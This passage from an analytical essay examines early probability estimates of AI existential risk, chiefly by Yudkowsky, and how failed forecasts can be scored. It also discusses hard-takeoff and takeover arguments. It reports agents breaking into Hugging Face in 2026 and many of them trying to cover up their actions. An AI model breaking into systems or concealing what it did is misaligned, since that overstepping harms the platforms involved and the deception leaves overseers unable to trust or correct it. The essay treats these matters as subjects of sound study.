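This is reasonable for deciding whether a neglected problem deserves more than a handful of researchers, but not for deciding whether to build AI at all. Suppose that without AI, other disasters would have a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that a friendly AI would prevent all of them. Building AI would then improve humanity's chances if the risk from AI is 15% and worsen them if it is 80%, though both risks are "larger than 10%". The figure also matters to anyone dividing money between several dangers. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, predicts that funders, career advisers and people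 choosing careers would very often say they highly value a good estimate of AI risk.

### Past cases and the fear of ridicule

Yudkowsky partly gave the lack of past cases as a reason. In his chapter on AI, he explained that the statistics people use for asteroids do not help with AI. In a companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), he added that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. But there he was explaining other people's complacency, not why he withheld his own estimate.

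The companion chapter also gives a good argument for using numbers. People tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all go right and underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. If humanity faces seven independent dangers of 10% each, for example, the chance that at least one strikes is 52%. Since extinction could come by any of several routes, someone who judges the risk by feeling alone will probably put it too low.

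Much less evidence suggests that these writers avoided giving numbers to protect their credibility. Yudkowsky's remark about looking silly is the closest to such evidence, but he mainly complained that people give invented numbers too much respect, which is nearly the opposite worry.

Not publishing a figure could also damage Yudkowsky's credibility. In 2010 a LessWrong critic gave him less than one chance in a billion of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project. The critic thought that Yudkowsky greatly overrated his own chances and that a more accurate view would improve his public relations. Another reader could not recall Yudkowsky ever guessing his odds of success, so the critic was apparently attacking an estimate that Yudkowsky had never stated.

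### The case for giving a figure anyway

Others faced the same ignorance but still published a number. Leslie, whose estimate Joy had quoted, put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more in 1996. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that a figure below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. His figure is not specific to AI and has no end date. Besides extinction, it includes any disaster that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can become.

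Bostrom defended subjective probabilities with the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people had worried would set fire to the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but the people deciding whether to test the bomb did not know it, so for them the risk was real. This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's demand for a theory, because people often have to decide before anyone has such a theory.

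Bostrom also described how to calculate the overall chance of success by assigning a probability to each way that things could go wrong, adding these up and subtracting the total from one. Simple addition works if no more than one of the disasters can happen. But he published a rough ranking of the dangers without their probabilities, so readers cannot check how he got to 25%, though "at least 25%" is still more informative than "substantial".

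Goertzel, who had for a time held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, wanted at least a clear argument. In his essay of October 2010, Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument for it laid out, so he assembled one himself:

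1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

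Goertzel found the first point reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values had already survived much change, and that AI would approach the level needed for a takeoff gradually enough for people to study it on the way. He accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but objected that showing a disaster is possible does not show that it is likely. This is a fair criticism of much of what the institute published. But Goertzel gave no odds either, and wrote that he did not know how to estimate the chance of a hard takeoff with any confidence.

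His version of the argument also shows how reasoning in words instead of numbers can mislead. If "fairly likely" means 60% and "highly likely" means 85%, the chance of a takeoff that ends badly is 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%. Few people would call that highly likely, but someone who reads the four points in order may not notice the drop.

A few days later, a LessWrong reader asked the institute to state its reasoning mathematically, including its probabilities and how it had reached them. One person replied that such numbers could only come from intuition. The reader answered that a formula with blanks would do, since people could fill in their own values. Another person's "professional opinion" was that such a paper would not be useful, and a third thought that nobody who understood the argument had had time to spell it out.

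Goertzel predicted that a formal version of the argument would produce a range of probabilities too broad to support either the Scary Idea or complacency. The physicist Michael Nielsen got a similarly broad range when he estimated the chance of a Singularity in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He put the chance that human-level machines can rapidly make themselves far more intelligent between 10% and 90%, and the chance of the next step in the argument between 20% and 90%. Multiplied together, those two steps alone give a range of 2% to 81%. Such a broad range is of little use for planning, but it shows that the argument so far cannot justify near certainty in either direction.

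Michael Anissimov, also at the institute, did not share Yudkowsky's distrust. He had helped present The Uncertain Future, and he told futurists to "stick your neck out" and use probabilities. He argued that people can record a number and update it as evidence comes in, but have to translate "pretty likely" into a number before they can use it.

The best-known defence of invented numbers came later, from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) used a standard problem about breast cancer. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. Alexander argued that a doctor who had forgotten the 1% would still do better to make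 up a figure and run the calculation. A doctor who guessed 10%, ten times too high, would get 48%, which is badly wrong but still much closer to the right answer than 80%.

Alexander also saw a danger in this method. Multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous stake can seem to prove that you should give everything you own to a cult, and people are good at rejecting such conclusions by intuition. He therefore wanted people to consult both the calculation and their intuition.

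His example makes the method look more useful for AI than it is. The doctor has good data for two of the three figures and invents only the third, whereas someone in 2010 estimating the chance of extinction from AI had to invent all of them. They could still use arithmetic to find that two of their beliefs contradicted each other, as Yudkowsky did with the collider, but not to decide which one to give up.

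## Which early forecasts can be checked, and should they affect trust in later ones?

The best-known early forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong. Yudkowsky expected nanowar before 2015 and a self-improving AI by about 2020, and neither happened. The Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass human intelligence by 2020, but it never built such an AI. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence still has four years left. These errors are a good reason to discount the probabilities Yudkowsky gave later, but weak evidence about whether his later arguments are sound.

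| Forecast | Made | Due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky: nanowar | 1999 | Before 2015 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky: a seed AI surpasses people | 1999 | 2020 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology arrives (95% chance) | About 2000 | 2002–2020 | Did not happen |
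| Singularity Institute: its own AI surpasses people | 2000 | 2005–2020 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil: machines match human intelligence | 2005 | About 2030 | Still open |

As of December 2026, the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still fall short of good professionals in some ordinary research work, and no AI has redesigned itself into something far more intelligent than any human. The early forecast dates for AI look some years too soon. The dates for nanotechnology look much worse, because nobody has built the self-replicating molecular machines that Yudkowsky feared, and nobody was close in 2015.

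The institute's miss is the mildest, since its staff called their date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky's range for nanotechnology is easier to score because he attached a probability to it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 95% ranges fail one time in twenty, so a single failure is evidence of overconfidence but not proof. Suppose you think it equally likely that his 95% ranges fail 5% of the time, as they should, or 45% of the time, roughly the rate in the experiments he cited in 2004. After this failure, the odds are nine to one that he was overconfident.

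He also knew of later dates for nanotechnology. In a 1999 essay quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he mentioned a graph that put it at around 2035, and he believed Drexler was suggesting 2013. He dismissed the graph because it predated recent advances in moving single atoms, and guessed "no later than 2010".

Some people who now check early forecasts do so carelessly. In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he gave until 2030 for its creation. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, marks his forecast as wrong because thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era, but that deadline applied only to the means. A critic could still argue that people lacked the means in 2023, though that is hard to judge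 before anyone knows what it takes. If somebody builds a superhuman AI in 2029 on computers much like those of 2023, Vinge will have been right about both the means and the creation.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from Boys Who Cried AI, attributes to Yudkowsky a forecast that nanotechnology had a greater than 70% chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015, but the wording it gives does not appear in the essay it cites. In 1999, he used 70% as his minimum estimate of the chance that humanity would not survive, counting all dangers.

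### Why survivors cannot score a forecast of extinction

That 70% is much harder to score than a date. Anyone looking back at a forecast of extinction lives in a civilisation that survived, so they can only find that the forecaster was too gloomy.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred planets each face a true 70% risk of extinction, and thirty survive. Each planet has two forecasters, one who says 70% and one who says 10%. A common scoring method counts extinction as 1 and survival as 0, then squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. On the thirty surviving planets, the first forecaster scores 0.49 and the second 0.01. Across all hundred planets, their average scores are 0.21 and 0.57. The first forecaster is much better overall, but survivors judging by their own planet's scores would prefer the second.

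Humanity's survival until 2026 also barely tests the AI part of the 1999 estimate, because the kind of AI he had in mind has not been built.

The same argument is a weak defence of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology dates. It would say that if nanotechnology usually kills everyone soon after it arrives, most survivors will find that it hasn't arrived yet. His range left a 5% chance that it would not come by 2020, and the figures reconstructed from his 1999 posts give people about a 6% chance of surviving it without timely AI. On those numbers, 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06), or about 47% of surviving civilisations, would have seen no nanotechnology by 2020. But most of those civilisations should have seen it running late and getting close, and people in 2020 did not.

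People can also check forecasts of the steps that would lead to a disaster. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might hide its intentions. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and that many tried to cover up their actions. This supports the warning about concealment, but it is far from showing that an AI could or would kill everyone.

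### What Yudkowsky said after 2011

Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about humanity's chances. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he recalled that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. Garfinkel's *On Deference* places that period in the early 2010s. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought survival was out of reach. MIRI had not worked out how to give an AI the right goals, and he expected no other group to do so in time. He thought that if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Vinge had made much the same argument about competition in 1993.

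Yudkowsky urged people to keep improving the odds of survival anyway, and he proposed measuring their progress by the logarithm of those odds. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling adds one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The measure gives people a reason to keep working when the chance is tiny, but it hides how little they would achieve. The first improvement saves humanity in one more case out of a thousand, while the second saves it in about 167 more.

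Yudkowsky gave no exact probability in the essay. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one person had heard second-hand that he put the risk at 99.99%. Another thought that he used such figures for the chance of doom "without miracles", and guessed that his real estimate was around 95%. Humanity's chance of survival would be 500 times as high at 95% as at 99.99%. He also rarely gave dates. Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

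In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published a book whose title states their main claim, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence made with current methods will have goals that nobody intended and will almost certainly kill everyone. In their view, people can still prevent this by not building one. Gioino reports that Soares compared the situation to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

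In October 2026 Soares also gave an overall figure with a date. He thought it more than 50% likely, though not inevitable, that humanity has less than a decade left. If he puts the risk at 95% once somebody builds a superintelligence, and ignores every other danger, he must think there is at least a 53% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.95) that somebody builds one within ten years.

People alive in 2036 will be able to check whether anyone has built superintelligence. If someone has, and people are still alive and safe from it, the main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is wrong, or at least far too strong. Nobody could confirm the claim this way, because if it is right, building superintelligence would kill everyone.

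On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated these questions online with three old acquaintances from the Extropians list: Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to a Mindplex writer who is firmly in favour of AI, he now considered Friendly AI a failed project because people build today's models without understanding how they work inside. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

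In 1999 he had argued that nobody could suppress AI indefinitely and that people should therefore hurry. More now argued for going ahead because ageing will otherwise kill everyone alive, a reason similar to the one Billy Brown gave for speed in 1999. The others also preferred several imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for a perfect one. If three safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one in a thousand gets through, but a superintelligence might find one trick that defeats all three.

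Most other people who work on these risks seem less pessimistic. In a February 2026 survey of attendees at an existential risk summit, the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### The case against relying on his estimates

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, partly in response to "Death with Dignity". He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have thought about AI for a long time. He found that Yudkowsky had a pattern of making dramatic, overconfident predictions.

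The nanotechnology forecast is Garfinkel's best example because it resembles the later one about AI. In both, Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel's other clear example is the institute's forecast about its own AI. He also quotes a prediction from the 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language created for the institute, that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

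He finds more overconfidence in the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program that could reprogram itself. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge mattered more, and today's AI does need enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Later results support Hanson on what AI needs but Yudkowsky on how general it can be. Yudkowsky had argued that a good AI design could work in many fields with little adjustment for each, and later systems, including the language model GPT-3, did this so well that they surprised even him. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that tried to write out everyday knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

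Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. This is an important limitation, because a list of misses cannot show how often someone is wrong. In later comments, he said he had first wanted to present the examples as the main predictions behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he could not defend that claim. He also conceded that he should have either argued properly for his conclusion about deference or dropped it.

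A satirical post on the same forum later reused the early forecasts. It multiplied 10⁵² possible future lives by a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them, which gives a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, that would justify spending $3 quadrillion on friendly AI, which the satirist offered to build for $1 million a year. The post is a good objection to multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous stake, but it applies less well to Yudkowsky's 1999 case for hurrying, which used chances of tens of per cent. The satirist also took Yudkowsky's 70% as the risk from nanotechnology alone.

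### Youth, renunciation and new reasons

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he was 19 when he made the nanowar forecast, and one of them compared quoting it to digging up a high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that hardly anyone that age decides a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then founds an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky largely rejected the excuse too, writing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue about AI forecasts, that by 1999 he was already "a minor public intellectual on the topic". His age makes the mistake easier to forgive and somewhat less informative about him in his forties, but it doesn't show that he stopped making such mistakes.

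Yudkowsky's renunciation is better evidence, because someone who notices an error is less likely to repeat it. In the 2021 dialogue, he quotes his dates for seed AI and nanowar and calls his younger self "plainly and simply wrong". Garfinkel missed that dialogue and thought Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these particular errors into account. The 2008 posts are indeed mostly about why Yudkowsky overlooked the danger of AI, with little about why his dates were wrong.

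The dialogue also contains a questionable excuse. When one character complains that the young forecaster gave no probability distribution, Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody gave one in 1999. Yet at about that time he gave a detailed one for nanotechnology in *The Plan to Singularity*, and it was still overconfident, since the actual outcome fell outside its 95% range.

He did change how he forecast. By 2011 he was refusing to say when an intelligence explosion would come, and in the dialogue he argues that people cannot date the arrival of AI without knowing how to build it. That is a sensible lesson to draw from getting dates wrong, but near certainty about what will happen when AI arrives needs separate support.

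The third defence is that his reasons changed. In 1999 he relied on guesses about when weapons would arrive and who would use them. Since about 2003 he has relied on the claim that an AI will pursue whatever goal it has and that very few goals are compatible with human survival. A mistake about the date of nanotechnology does not affect that claim, so readers should judge it separately.

His habits of judgment are still relevant, because they can persist when the subject changes. In both cases he reached a dramatic conclusion by reasoning, with little data to correct him. On his later view, acting on the first conclusion was also dangerous, because people who trusted his 1999 estimate and successfully built an AI to his 1997 design would have caused the extinction they were trying to prevent. He deserves credit for finding this mistake himself, but it is also a strong reason not to share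 his confidence.

Few of Yudkowsky's later forecasts can be scored. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2022) compared predictions with him about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance. The prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano as giving 8%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold.

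This result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which is modest evidence, and he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. The contest shows that Yudkowsky's expectations about the speed of AI progress are not always too dramatic, but it doesn't test his view of AI's goals.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who does pioneering work. He thought people should follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's ideas but correct for his overconfidence. He also thought that even an estimate twice as high as it should be would rarely change which projects deserve money.

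The exact probability of an AI catastrophe often matters little for projects on AI safety, but it matters more when people choose between working on AI and on other dangers. If AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered plague helps in the long run only in the other 10% of cases. If the risk is actually 45%, preventing the plague helps in 55% of cases, which makes it more than five times as valuable. Another reader compared risks of 99.99% and 50%, which changes the value by a factor of 5,000.

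Even if you discount Yudkowsky's estimate heavily, the risk remains substantial. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's overall outlook a 15% or 20% chance of being right. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms. Suppose you give Yudkowsky's outlook a 20% chance, with a 95% risk if it is right and a 4% risk, within Garfinkel's range, if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 22%, which is more than five times the 4% figure.
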